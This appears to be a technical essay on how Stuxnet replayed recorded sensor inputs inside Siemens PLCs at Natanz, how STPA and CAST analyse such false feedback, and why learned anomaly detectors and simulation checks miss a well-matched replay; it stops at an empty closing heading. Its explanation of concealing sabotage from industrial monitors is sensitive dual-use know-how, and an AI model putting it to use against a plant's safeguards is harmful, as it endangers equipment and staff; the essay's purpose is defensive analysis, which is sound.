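# Replayed Sensor Readings in Stuxnet and What They Mean for Learned Anomaly Detectors

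## Control loops, hazard analysis and detectors trained on normal data

An anomaly detector for an industrial plant can learn from recorded data what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when live readings depart from it. The detector depends entirely on the readings it receives, so an attacker can hide what the plant is doing by recording readings on a normal day and later sending them in place of the live ones. This is called replay. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, used it against the plant's own control logic and operator displays.

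### The control loop

A simple control loop can keep a water tank from running dry or overflowing. Water enters through a motorised valve and leaves through a pump. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC opens the valve when the reading drops below a low mark and closes it when the reading rises above a high mark.

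The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes loops of this kind in general terms. In its terms, the PLC is the controller, the valve is the actuator, and the tank with its water is the controlled process. The level reading is feedback, meaning information about the state of a process that returns to the people or equipment controlling or monitoring it. Commands go down from the controller to the process, and feedback comes back up. A real plant has many such loops stacked on one another, because a controller at one level is itself controlled by someone higher up.

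For the tank, the next level up is the control room. The PLC passes its readings to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, software that stores the process data and displays it to operators, who step in when something looks wrong. The detector usually runs here too. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes an arrangement in which the PLCs report sensor values to the SCADA system, which feeds them to the detector. A level reading therefore passes through the sensor, the PLC, the SCADA system and the links between them before the detector scores it. If the reading changes anywhere on that path, the detector scores the changed value, because it has no direct connection to the tank.

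### Process models and losses without a failure

A controller chooses its commands based on its process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process. Feedback keeps the model up to date. A human operator's process model is a mental model. In software, it may be a few program variables, as Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The PLC's process model of the tank can be just the last level reading.

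Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a process model can come apart from reality:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
- The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never.
- The design never included the feedback that the controller needed.

None of the four requires a broken part. Their example of the first is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the loss from false feedback to a false process model, then to an unsafe command, then to the crash. The software met its requirements, which did not mention the spurious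 signals even though engineers expected them.

People can also hold a false process model. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. Operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had retested it. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hot spots that formed, and the operators added heat because they thought the start-up was going too slowly. Leveson notes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst. An automatic protection system, working as designed, made things worse when it closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas that was building up pressure.

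An attacker can create the same mismatch on purpose. Researchers who study attacks on plants often use SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down version of a working water treatment plant, and the data recorded on it. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes a SWaT attack that lowers the reported water level by half a millimetre a second for seven minutes, about 21 centimetres in all, to make a tank overflow. A PLC that receives these false readings can keep filling the tank even when the valve, pump and control program are all working correctly.

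### STAMP, CAST and STPA-Sec

Older safety methods explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture enters a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit the equipment nearby. Prevention then means breaking the chain with better metal, spare parts or a barrier. The lander fits this model poorly because no failed component started the chain. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains losses by inadequate control. It treats safety as enforcing constraints on how the system behaves, such as a maximum pressure in a vessel. The analyst asks why the controls did not enforce those constraints, and component failure is still one possible answer.

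STAMP is a theory of causes that engineers apply through separate methods. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to analyse a loss that has already happened, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find ways a system could reach a hazardous state, ideally before it is built. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate action. Their method, STPA-Sec, starts a security analysis from the system structure that lets an attack end in a loss, rather than from the attacker.

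The analysis runs as follows, with the tank as the example.

1. Losses. The people with a stake in the plant name what they will not accept, for instance flood damage to the plant or injury to staff.
2. Hazards. Analysts name the system states that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Here that is water above the rim of the tank. Turning the hazard round gives a first constraint: the water must stay below the rim.
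3. Control structure. They draw the loops, with every controller, its commands and the feedback it receives.
4. Unsafe control actions. For each command they ask in what context it would produce a hazard. There are four types to check: the controller does not give a command that is needed, gives one that does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. "The PLC does not close the inlet valve when the tank is full" belongs to the first type.
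5. Loss scenarios. They work backwards from each unsafe control action to its causes. The PLC leaves the valve open because its process model holds a low level, and the process model holds a low level because the reading is wrong. The analyst must then explain how the reading came to be wrong. Other scenarios start from a correct command that the valve never carries out.
6. Constraints. Each unsafe control action, turned round, becomes a rule for the controller ("the PLC must close the inlet valve when the tank is full"). The scenarios supply further requirements, among them requirements on the feedback itself.

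The handbook divides the analysis into four steps, which produce constraints as they proceed. Deliberate action enters only at the fifth item in the list. When a scenario depends on feedback, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read it. This small addition is useful for analyzing replay because it treats a level sensor stuck at yesterday's value and an attacker sending yesterday's value as two causes of the same scenario, in which the PLC acts on a reading that does not match the current level. The analyst can see the need for a constraint without knowing who might attack or how likely an attack is.

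How much the method finds still depends on the people who apply it, especially when they write the scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build them, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Leveson, who developed STPA, concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist between it and HAZOP, the older method that is standard in the process industry, and that many of the published ones have methodological weaknesses. The case for using STPA-Sec to analyse replay is more modest and easier to defend, namely that the method treats the truth of the feedback as something the design has to secure.

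### How a learned detector works

A learned detector gets its definition of normal from a model fitted to recorded plant data, not from rules written by engineers. Engineers usually train the model on normal data alone. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that normal operation is often easier to record than a comprehensive set of attacks. The SWaT dataset, for example, contains 25 sensor signals and 26 actuator signals, sampled once a second for eleven days. Seven days of normal operation are used for training, and the other four, which mix normal operation with 36 attacks, are used for testing.

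After training, the detector works through the live data one window at a time, a window being a short run of consecutive time steps. The model either predicts the next readings from the recent ones or compresses the current readings and reconstructs them. The detector then compares the model's output with the readings it actually received. A common measure of the gap is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

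where n is the number of signals, xᵢ is the reading of signal i and x̂ᵢ is the model's value for it. If the error exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers pick the threshold by judgement or derive it from the errors that the model makes on normal data.

In an invented example, the detector receives three signals from the tank, each scaled from 0 to 1: water level 0.80, pressure at the base of the tank 0.80, and inflow 0.50. The model reconstructs them as 0.78, 0.82 and 0.47. The squared gaps are 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0009, and their mean is about 0.0006. If someone falsifies only the level reading, changing it to 0.30, the model still reconstructs the level as about 0.70, because high pressure always went with a high level in the training data. The squared gap for that signal rises to 0.16 and the mean to about 0.054, some ninety times higher. With a threshold of 0.01,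 the detector raises an alarm only in the second case.

The threshold test measures only how well the readings fit the learned pattern. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) trains its detector on 1,130,950 normal observations from an industrial security dataset. It states the premise that a model trained only on normal behaviour should reconstruct common patterns accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. Treating unfamiliar readings as signs of an attack and familiar ones as safe is a further assumption.

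The main families differ in the kind of model they fit.

- An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes the readings through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds them on the other side.
- A recurrent or convolutional predictor forecasts the next readings, the recurrent kind by carrying a memory from step to step and the convolutional kind by sliding small filters along the record.
- A subspace method such as principal component analysis finds the few directions in which normal readings vary together, and measures how far a new reading lies outside them.
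- A program that mines invariants searches the normal data for rules that always hold, such as "the level does not rise while the inlet valve is closed", and the detector raises an alarm when the plant breaks one.

Work from 2026 still draws on the older designs. *From Patterns to Threats* uses a deep autoencoder, and *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) applies a recurrent network to water treatment. *IstGPT* (2026) departs further from those designs by combining a large language model with a graph of the plant's signals. Newer architectures may learn normal behavior in more detail, but they receive their readings by the same route as the older ones.

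### Recall and false alarms

Two figures describe a detector's performance: recall, the share of attacked time steps it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of normal time windows on which it raises an alarm. Suppose a test record has 1,000 time steps, 100 of them under attack, and each window is one step long. If the detector flags 70 of the attacked steps and 18 of the 900 normal ones, its recall is 70/100, or 0.70, and its false-alarm rate is 18/900, or 2 per cent. At one window a second, that rate produces more than 1,700 false alarms in a day of normal operation.

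Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so an operator who raises it to get fewer false alarms misses more attacks. This tradeoff gets worse when a plant's normal behaviour changes. Abdelaty and colleagues point to a sensor in SWaT that read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data but between 168 and 267 in the test data. They also note that a backup pump stands idle until the main pump stops, so if it never ran during training, its first normal use looks like an anomaly.

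Recall can also be misleading because it counts time steps. The attacks in SWaT last from two minutes to nine hours, so the longest counts as much as 270 of the shortest. A detector could flag the nine-hour attack, miss most of the brief ones and still have respectable recall. Evaluations therefore also need to report how many separate attacks were detected, and Abdelaty and colleagues complain that at least one earlier evaluation did not.

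## What Stuxnet recorded and replayed at Natanz

Stuxnet carried two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz. The earlier one closed valves to raise the gas pressure, and the later one changed the centrifuges' speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a control-system security consultant who had been publishing analyses of the code since 2010, found that only the valve attack recorded the plant's inputs and replayed them to its control logic. The speed attack stopped the control logic from running. Popular accounts often combine the two attacks, describing malware that destroyed centrifuges by changing their speed while it played recorded readings to the control room. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

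### Cascades and gas pressure

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor, which separates the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants join many of them into a cascade. At the time of the attacks, a Natanz cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and the centrifuges in each stage shared pipes. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, the feed stage, which had 24 centrifuges. Enriched gas (the product) left at one end of the cascade and depleted gas (the tails) at the other.

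The Natanz centrifuge, the IR-1, was an old European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. According to Langner, Iran tolerated constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke, and it kept production going with an unusual protection system. Each centrifuge had three fast shut-off valves that isolated it when a sensor detected dangerous vibration. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure in the others, so Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve that released gas into a dump line whenever the pressure passed a set value.

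Pressure matters because the centrifuges operate close to vacuum. A slight rise disturbs the enrichment, a moderate one pushes more gas into the rotor and puts more stress on its wall, and a large enough one turns the gas solid. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) gives a theoretical estimate of 20 to 30 torr for the normal pressure at the rotor wall and about 130 torr for the condensation point, at 27 °C. Five times the normal pressure would be 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes the condensation point. An uneven layer of solid on the wall can make the rotor wobble until it strikes its casing.

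### Two attacks on two controllers

The attacks targeted two Siemens PLC models. The valve attack ran on the larger S7-417, which controlled the protection system. Each S7-417 handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The speed attack ran on the smaller S7-315, which controlled the drive system that set rotor speed. Each cascade had its own S7-315.

Analysts found the two attacks in reverse order. The version found in 2010 carried out the speed attack, but it also contained disabled code for the valve attack. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the main report by the security company Symantec, judged that code unfinished because one function was missing and the rest could not run without it. Two years later Symantec identified an older version in which the valve attack was complete. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) traces this version back to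 November 2007, when somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service, and dates the registration of one of its command servers to November 2005. The order of discovery probably explains much of the confusion in popular accounts. The recording code and the speed code were in the same file in the 2010 version, and Langner himself first assumed that both attacks ran at once.

In April 2026, CSO Online's *Researchers unearth industrial sabotage malware that predated Stuxnet by 5 years* (2026) reported that the security company SentinelOne had found samples of fast16, malware active in 2005 that corrupted high-precision arithmetic in engineering software. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the possible effects ranged from faulty research results to catastrophic damage to equipment. The headline counts the five years from Stuxnet's discovery,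 but that server registration in 2005 makes the two projects roughly contemporary. The find changes Stuxnet's place in the history of sabotage malware, but it doesn't affect the account of the replay because fast16 falsified calculations, not sensor readings.

| | Valve attack | Speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Stuxnet 0.5, in existence by 2007 | Stuxnet 1.x, from 2009 |
| Controller | S7-417 | S7-315 |
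| What it changed | Valve positions, and through them gas pressure | Rotor speed |
| The plant's own control logic | Ran on recorded inputs | Did not run |
| What displays would have shown | Recorded readings | The last speeds before the attack (Langner) or recorded speeds (Falliere and colleagues) |
| Length of one run | Up to a little over two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |

### The valve attack

McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the valve attack from the code. The code first waited for the enrichment process to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. It checked, among other things, that the cascades had been operating long enough, that certain valves had stopped changing position and that most of the associated pressure readings were within an expected range. A recording made at that point looks normal because the process was running normally.

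The code then took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart. Langner's *Code complexity* (2010) put the recording at up to 15 seconds, but Falliere and colleagues counted 21 one-second copies in 2011, and Langner's 2013 report also gives 21 seconds.

Next the code closed the shut-off valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade under attack, up to six cascades at a time. It isolated every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages and none in the feed stage. Gas kept flowing into the feed stage while its normal exits were blocked, so that pressure would build up in the 54 centrifuges still open. Throughout, the controller's program received the 21 seconds of recorded inputs in a loop.

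The valves stayed closed until the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value or a time limit ran out. The longest limit was 2 hours and 3 minutes, long enough for the recording to repeat about 350 times. The code then opened most of a second group of valves and waited about three minutes. For another seven minutes it kept supplying false readings and blocked any attempt to change the devices, then returned to waiting. Falliere and colleagues had estimated that the whole attack phase lasted about seven minutes, but they were working from the incomplete code.

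Some of the false readings did not come from the 21 snapshots. The code stored the normal operating pressure separately at the start of the attack. A little later, it opened valves at the end of one cascade to obtain a low pressure reading, which it saved for the replay. If it had failed to obtain the normal pressure properly, it used default values written into the code beforehand. The term "replay" is therefore slightly inaccurate. Most of the false feedback was an unaltered recording from an earlier moment, but the attack itself caused the low pressure reading, and some values may never have come from a sensor.

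### Where the readings were falsified

In the valve attack, Stuxnet falsified the sensor readings inside the PLC, so the sensors and their wiring could be working perfectly. Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010) explains how. In every cycle, the controller first copies its inputs into memory. The PLC program usually reads this copy, known as the process image, instead of the electrical signals, so that its values stay consistent while it runs. The controller's built-in software normally does the copying, but Stuxnet took it over. It copied the real values between attacks and filled the process image with recorded ones during an attack.

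In the earlier water tank example, the level sensor would measure the true level and send it to the PLC, where an old value would replace it before the control program read it. Everything that gets its data from the PLC's memory would get the old value too. At Natanz there were three such recipients.

- The plant's own control logic kept running, but on recorded inputs. Stuxnet also disconnected its outputs, so any command it gave to a valve had no effect.
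- Software alarms compared the recorded readings with their limits and found nothing wrong.
- Operators saw the recorded readings on the SCADA displays in the control room.

The replay hid the attack from the operators and also fed false readings to the control program. Langner argues in *How to Hijack a Controller* that false inputs alone would cause havoc in most plants because the control program would stop responding to changes in the process. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the same false feedback gave both the control logic and the operators a false process model.

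In another post from his early analysis, Langner stressed that Stuxnet recorded its data at the plant it was attacking and did not bring static data along. The recorded values were realistic in every detail but had no relation to what was happening at the inputs during the replay. A learned detector connected to the SCADA system would have received this same recording of its own plant.

### The pressure controllers

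False inputs in the S7-417 could not by themselves have kept the pressure rising. According to Langner's analysis, the S7-417 did not directly operate the exhaust valves, which released excess gas. Each stage had a small dedicated controller that read a pressure sensor and opened the exhaust valve when the reading passed the set value. These controllers did not use the process image that Stuxnet was falsifying, so they should have relieved the pressure.

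According to Langner, the attack also de-calibrated the pressure sensors. A pressure sensor converts pressure into an electrical signal imperfectly, so engineers correct the error by setting which true pressure the pressure controller assigns to each signal. If malicious code overwrote that correction, the controller could interpret every signal as normal pressure, however high the real pressure climbed, and would never open the valve. This step does not involve replay, because the controller receives the sensor's current, genuine signal and converts it to the wrong pressure.

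The attackers had to use the same trick in several other places. With the gas flow blocked, the sensors at the feed inlet would have shown critically high pressure, and those at the product and tails outlets would have shown critically low pressure. Either reading would have closed the main feed valves and set off an alarm. Langner counts 21 pressure controllers per cascade, 15 of them for the exhaust valves, and notes that one tactic was enough for all of them because they used the same products and logic. Having 21 controllers therefore gave the plant little more protection against this kind of tampering than having one.

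Langner presents de-calibration as an inference: "With some uncertainty left we assume" that the attack used it instead of direct commands to close the valves. This depends on his further assumption that a separate gateway linked the pressure controllers to the S7-417's network, since the controllers he identified in footage from Natanz had no built-in connection to it. The inference also fits awkwardly with Symantec's account. McDonald and colleagues have the attack stop when a pressure sensor at or near the feed stage shows a large enough rise. If both accounts are right and de-calibration made all stage readings look normal, the attack code must have had another source for this figure. That source was perhaps the raw signal before correction, though this is conjecture.

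Langner and Symantec also disagree about what the valves do. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec describe up to 25 "auxiliary valves" per cascade, and take them to control the flow of gas into or out of each stage or the whole cascade. Langner replied that the first fifteen are the overpressure relief valves, one for each stage. His evidence is a control-room display filmed in 2010, on which arrows beside the valves point out of the centrifuges and into a separate collecting line. The Institute for Science and International Security, which discussed the code with Symantec, also thought most of the valves could belong to the dump line.

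The display and the institute's reading make Langner's view more likely. If he is right, the code was emptying the cascades into the dump tank when it opened most of these valves in the attack's last phase. He also needs the de-calibration step to explain why the relief valves stayed shut while the pressure rose. If the auxiliary valves only separated one stage from the next, there would be less to explain.

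### The speed attack

The later attack was much simpler. An IR-1 normally turns at 63,000 revolutions per minute. In one run, Stuxnet raised the speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. In the next, about a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing the centrifuges almost to a standstill, at 120 revolutions per minute, and bringing them back up to speed. Falliere and colleagues give the settings as drive frequencies of 1,410, 2 and 1,064 hertz, which closely match these speeds, since one hertz is 60 revolutions per minute. Higher speed puts more stress on the rotor wall. Each time the rotor slows down or speeds up, it passes through critical speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

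Langner and Falliere and colleagues agree that Stuxnet suspended the original program in the S7-315 while it sent its own commands to the drives. The suspended program received no false inputs. Langner's 2011 article explains that Stuxnet had no need to change the values from the drives because the legitimate code was no longer in control. The suspended code included a routine that the controller normally runs every tenth of a second. Falliere and colleagues point out that if the plant used this routine for emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed the trouble could not have shut down safely.

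The disagreement is about the displays, which Langner explains without any recording. SCADA software reads rotor speeds from the controller's memory, which the control logic keeps up to date. Once the logic stops, the memory keeps the speeds from just before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen value looks correct.

Siemens software on a Windows computer communicates with the PLC through a library file, which Stuxnet replaced with its own version. Falliere and colleagues report that Stuxnet recorded the earlier operating frequencies and, during the sabotage, played them back through this library to WinCC, Siemens' SCADA product.

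The two claims partly concern different places. Langner denies that recording and playback happened inside the controller, while Falliere and colleagues place them on the Windows side, between the controller and the WinCC monitoring software. Their account is a few sentences long and does not trace how the playback worked. It follows a list of altered library functions, some of which they say remained unclear to them. Even if they are right, it may be that nobody at Natanz saw the replayed readings. Langner could not find WinCC on any screen in footage of the control rooms, although he allows that it might have run on panels inside the cascade hall.

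The speed attack sent no replayed readings to the plant's control logic. Any display that took its speeds from the infected controllers would have shown a steady, normal value, whether that value was frozen or recorded.

### Signals that stayed true

Neither attack could falsify everything, and the valve attack depended on accurate readings. Langner found that the attack code used the real inputs while the control logic ran on the recording. The code needed them to determine when the pressure had risen far enough. The true state of the cascades was therefore available throughout the attack, in the same controller that supplied the false readings.

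Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor, which the Institute for Science and International Security considers the most important sensor for detecting a crash. Langner thinks the attackers probably relied on these sensors too, to stop an attack before the damage became obvious. But the vibration signals went to the protection system, whose controller Stuxnet had taken over. During the valve attack, operators presumably saw recorded readings for vibration, as they did for everything else.

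In the speed attack, the vibration sensors were much more useful. The protection system was separate from the drive system, and Stuxnet did not try to disable it, so it would still detect the vibration if rotors cracked and isolate the machines. The protection system's main display showed a running centrifuge as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot, so operators could have seen the grey dots multiply while the speed readings stayed normal. They would have known that something was breaking centrifuges, but not what it was. Grey dots were also common at Natanz, where centrifuges had been failing from the start.

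The speed attack could also be heard. Langner points out that experienced staff in the hall would have noticed 164 centrifuges slowing from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then speeding up again, provided they had taken off their protective headsets. If the plant used WinCC, Stuxnet would have synchronised the attack across as many as six cascades, making the change in sound even more obvious.

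Stuxnet also left traces in the control equipment. The speed attack blocked the normal program for up to an hour, and Langner expects that experienced engineers would eventually have discovered this with the diagnostic functions of their engineering software. He adds that an infected WinCC system contacted the controllers every five seconds for data that did not belong in a legitimate program, and that his team recognised this traffic as suspicious in the laboratory.

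Falliere and colleagues describe how Stuxnet made diagnosis harder by replacing a library file with one that hid its changes from anyone who inspected a controller through an infected computer. When an engineer requested an altered block of code, the file returned a clean copy, and it left Stuxnet's own blocks out of the list. An engineer needed a clean computer to see the real program, and a reason to suspect the infected one. Capturing network traffic with separate equipment avoided this problem. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010.

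### How much damage the attacks did

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the valve attack worked. McDonald and colleagues leave the question open, but infer from the change of method that the attack did not fully meet the attackers' goals. Langner notes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had other causes.

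The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the damage a successful run could have done. If the code also blocked the cascade's product and tails outlets, pressure would build up in the 54 open centrifuges, a third of the cascade, and could destroy them all. If the 24 centrifuges in the feed stage survived, up to 30 would be lost, or about 18 per cent. With the outlets open, a brief surge of gas just after the valves closed could destroy the same 30. The 110 isolated centrifuges might also be damaged, because gas trapped inside them would keep circulating and heat up.

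The institute then compared these estimates with the plant's record. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed in the early period, close to the estimated 18 per cent. The institute also examined quarterly figures from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The plant should use about ten units of uranium for each unit of enriched product. For most of 2007, and again from late 2008 into 2009, it used more, which might mean that gas was going into the dump tanks. Output per centrifuge also fell sharply between late 2008 and early 2009.

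These figures come from outside the control system, so Stuxnet's replay could not have altered them. But they are not enough to tell sabotage from ordinary operating problems. The institute concedes that incompetent operation could explain the crash rate, and that Stuxnet probably did not cause all of the waste in the dump tanks. It calls its conclusion preliminary.

The analysts disagree about what the attackers wanted from the valve attack. The institute thinks the attackers aimed to raise the pressure enough to damage or destroy centrifuges, possibly a limited number at a time. Langner believes they meant to wear the rotors out so that they broke early, perhaps long after a run had ended, while avoiding a mass failure that would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. If he is right, the crashes would not coincide with the attacks, and even a complete record of failures might not show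 how well the valve attack worked.

The evidence for the speed attack is better. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more breakage than they expected even from this unreliable model, and it came after the version with the speed attack began to spread in June 2009. They concluded that Stuxnet could have caused the breakage, but noted that mechanical and operational faults were the usual explanations for trouble with the IR-1.

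## What system-theoretic analyses of Stuxnet found

Langner and the Symantec researchers worked out what Stuxnet's code did, and *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems* (Nourian and Madnick, 2018) examines what in the plant's design allowed it to succeed. Nourian and Madnick used CAST, the STAMP method for analyzing past losses, and knew of no equally detailed published STAMP-based analysis of a major attack on a physical plant. An earlier version of the paper appeared as an MIT working paper (Nourian and Madnick, 2014).

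They claimed that CAST could have identified the hazards behind the centrifuge breakdowns in time for designers to remove them. They also claimed that it finds hazards missed by older methods, particularly failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component might fail.

### Five threats and their constraints

In CAST, the analyst first identifies the hazards, the constraints that would prevent them, the control structure and the events that led to the loss. The analyst then looks for inadequate control at each level, in the interactions between components and in outside or changing conditions, and finally makes recommendations. Nourian and Madnick spend most of their analysis on the threats, the constraints and the control structure.

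They name five threats and pair each with a constraint. They use "threat" more broadly than STAMP uses "hazard". A centrifuge turning at a safe speed that nobody requested is not in a hazardous state, but it counts as a threat because its operators don't want it in that state.

| Threat | In the Stuxnet case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| False results reported to controllers | SCADA received false results, so operators did not recognise the damage | Controllers must receive the correct results |
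| Unrequested operations executed | Centrifuges ran at speeds that neither SCADA nor an operator had requested | Centrifuges must run at the requested speed, and only legitimate operations may take place |
| Operations concealed from controllers | SCADA had no view of the malicious operations | The system must detect tampering with operations or communications |
| Whole system blind to the real state | SCADA did not receive the actual sensor results | The system must detect tampering with operations or communications |
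| Delayed reporting | Stuxnet could have held results back but did not | Results must arrive in time for the controller to act on them |

The constraint on delay follows from their description of the plant, in which a late result may lead to a hazardous state. Three of the threats overlap heavily, because replaying sensor readings supplies false results, conceals the attacker's operations and leaves the system blind.

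### Sixteen control loops and 35 contributing threats

To find out why the plant had not enforced these constraints, Nourian and Madnick drew its control structure at three levels of detail. In the least detailed drawing, an operator sends commands to the SCADA system through a graphical interface and gets results back. In the second, the SCADA system controls three lower controllers: one for centrifuge speed, one for enrichment and one that collects the centrifuges' sensor data. The most detailed drawing shows how those three controllers interact.

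They identified sixteen control loops and judged that five had contributed directly to the threats. A search of the loops for missing controls produced 35 more specific threats. For example, the plant had no module to verify results, so false ones could reach the controllers. None of the loops verified the input to an operation either, so the plant could execute operations that nobody had requested. Nourian and Madnick sort the 35 into five categories, each of them a control that the plant lacked:

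- verifying the inputs and outputs of each component
- verifying who issued a command and who received it
- predicting the effects that emerge from control loops at higher or lower levels
- verifying that the software in SCADA systems, PLCs and other devices is authentic
- securing the communication between components

The figure of 35 is a poor measure of how vulnerable the plant was. The missing input check occurs in every loop, so a drawing with more loops would probably have produced a higher total. The categories are more useful because a designer can compare them with a different plant.

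The analysis also found that even if a low-level loop verified its results, malware could send false ones to a higher loop before the verification finished, and the higher loop would act on them. Nourian and Madnick attribute this to an incomplete process model, because the design does not define the order in which results should arrive. They conclude that some of the threats came from weak access control, but most came from inadequate control over how components interact.

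### The comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, engineers list the ways in which each component can fail and work out the effect on the whole system. They then rank the failures by a risk priority number:

RPN = severity × probability of occurrence × detection ranking

Nourian and Madnick argue that an FMEA would have missed the attack. They note that the malicious speed request came from an authorised source, and that the sensor in the loop that carried it was healthy, since it received requests and responded to them. An FMEA could therefore have rated the loop as safe. A CAST analyst would instead ask whether anything in the loop ensured that the centrifuge ran at the speed the operator wanted, and would find that nothing did.

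The argument fits the valve attack even better, which did not depend on any faulty sensor. The formula is also hard to apply to attacks, because engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a sensor fails, but not how likely an attack is. Nourian and Madnick add that FMEA considers single failures, not combinations. During the replay, every input that the control program read came from the same recording, so the readings agreed with one another. An engineer considering one wrong pressure reading alone might reasonably expect it to differ noticeably from neighbouring readings and rate it as easy to detect.

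However, Nourian and Madnick only reasoned about what an FMEA of the plant would contain; they did not carry one out. Instruments do get stuck, so a careful team could list "reading stays normal while the process does not" as a failure mode, which would lead to much the same question as CAST. Nourian and Madnick also compare CAST with ordinary FMEA, although they cite earlier work that adapted FMEA to security. They make a good case that FMEA does not direct an analyst's attention to false feedback from healthy equipment, but they have not shown that a competent team using it would have overlooked the problem.

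### Checking results against a simulation

Nourian and Madnick recommend that interacting components authenticate one another, so that malware cannot inject commands or parameters. They also recommend a secure channel between sensors and controllers, or a lightweight cryptographic check on the source of each result. How much these measures help depends on where the readings are falsified, and at Natanz Stuxnet falsified them inside the PLC, after they had arrived.

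Their remaining recommendation is a "result verification controller" that would simulate the operation the operator requested and compare the outcome with the reported results. A mismatch would indicate tampering.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Natanz already had such a check. It describes the plant as having an automatic algorithm that simulates each operation and compares the results with those received. Later it states that no controller checked the validity of results, and proposes a simulation as the remedy. If the algorithm existed, Stuxnet got past it, but Nourian and Madnick give no source for it.

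It is possible to work out whether such a check would detect a replay. Let u be the operator's command, s(u) the result that the simulation predicts for it, r the reported reading and ε the permitted difference. The check passes when

|r − s(u)| ≤ ε

Suppose that the simulation is perfect, that the verifier receives the operator's true command and that the attacker cannot tamper with the verifier. The operator has requested 63,000 revolutions per minute, so s(u) is 63,000. Malware drives the rotor at 84,600 and replays a reading recorded while the plant was obeying the same command, so r is also 63,000. The difference between s(u) and r is zero, and the check passes. A true reading would have differed from the simulation by 21,600.

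The check fails because it depends on the reported reading changing with the rotor speed. The true speed does not appear in the inequality, so it cannot affect the outcome. A better simulation would not help, because the recording already matches what an accurate simulation predicts. The check would miss the valve attack for the same reason, since the simulation would predict normal pressures for valves in their usual positions and the 21 seconds of recorded inputs would contain normal pressures.

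The check would still catch some attacks. If the operator requested a new speed of 60,000 during the replay, the simulation would follow the new command while the recording stayed at 63,000, and the verifier would raise an alarm. The check would also catch an attacker who sent invented values that did not fit the command. But Stuxnet's valve attack started from a steady state, when operators have little reason to issue new commands, and ended within hours.

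The simulation could instead run on the command that actually reaches the drive. It would then predict 84,600, and the mismatch with the recorded 63,000 would reveal the attack. However, the infected PLC issued that command, so the verifier would have to obtain it from a source the attacker does not control. In either design, the check detects a well-matched replay only if the verifier has at least one reading of the process, or of the command sent to it, that the attacker cannot falsify.

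This conclusion is an inference from the published design. Nourian and Madnick did not report building the verifier or testing it against a recording.

The working paper argued that verification is easy at the lower levels because fewer parties are involved. The journal version points towards a solution by instead recommending local verifiers that are "independent of the control structure flow". Independence is a much better reason to verify locally, but only if the verifier's readings are also independent, which the paper does not specify. A separate program that read from the PLC's process image would be independent of the control logic but would still receive the replayed readings.

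### What an observer can deduce

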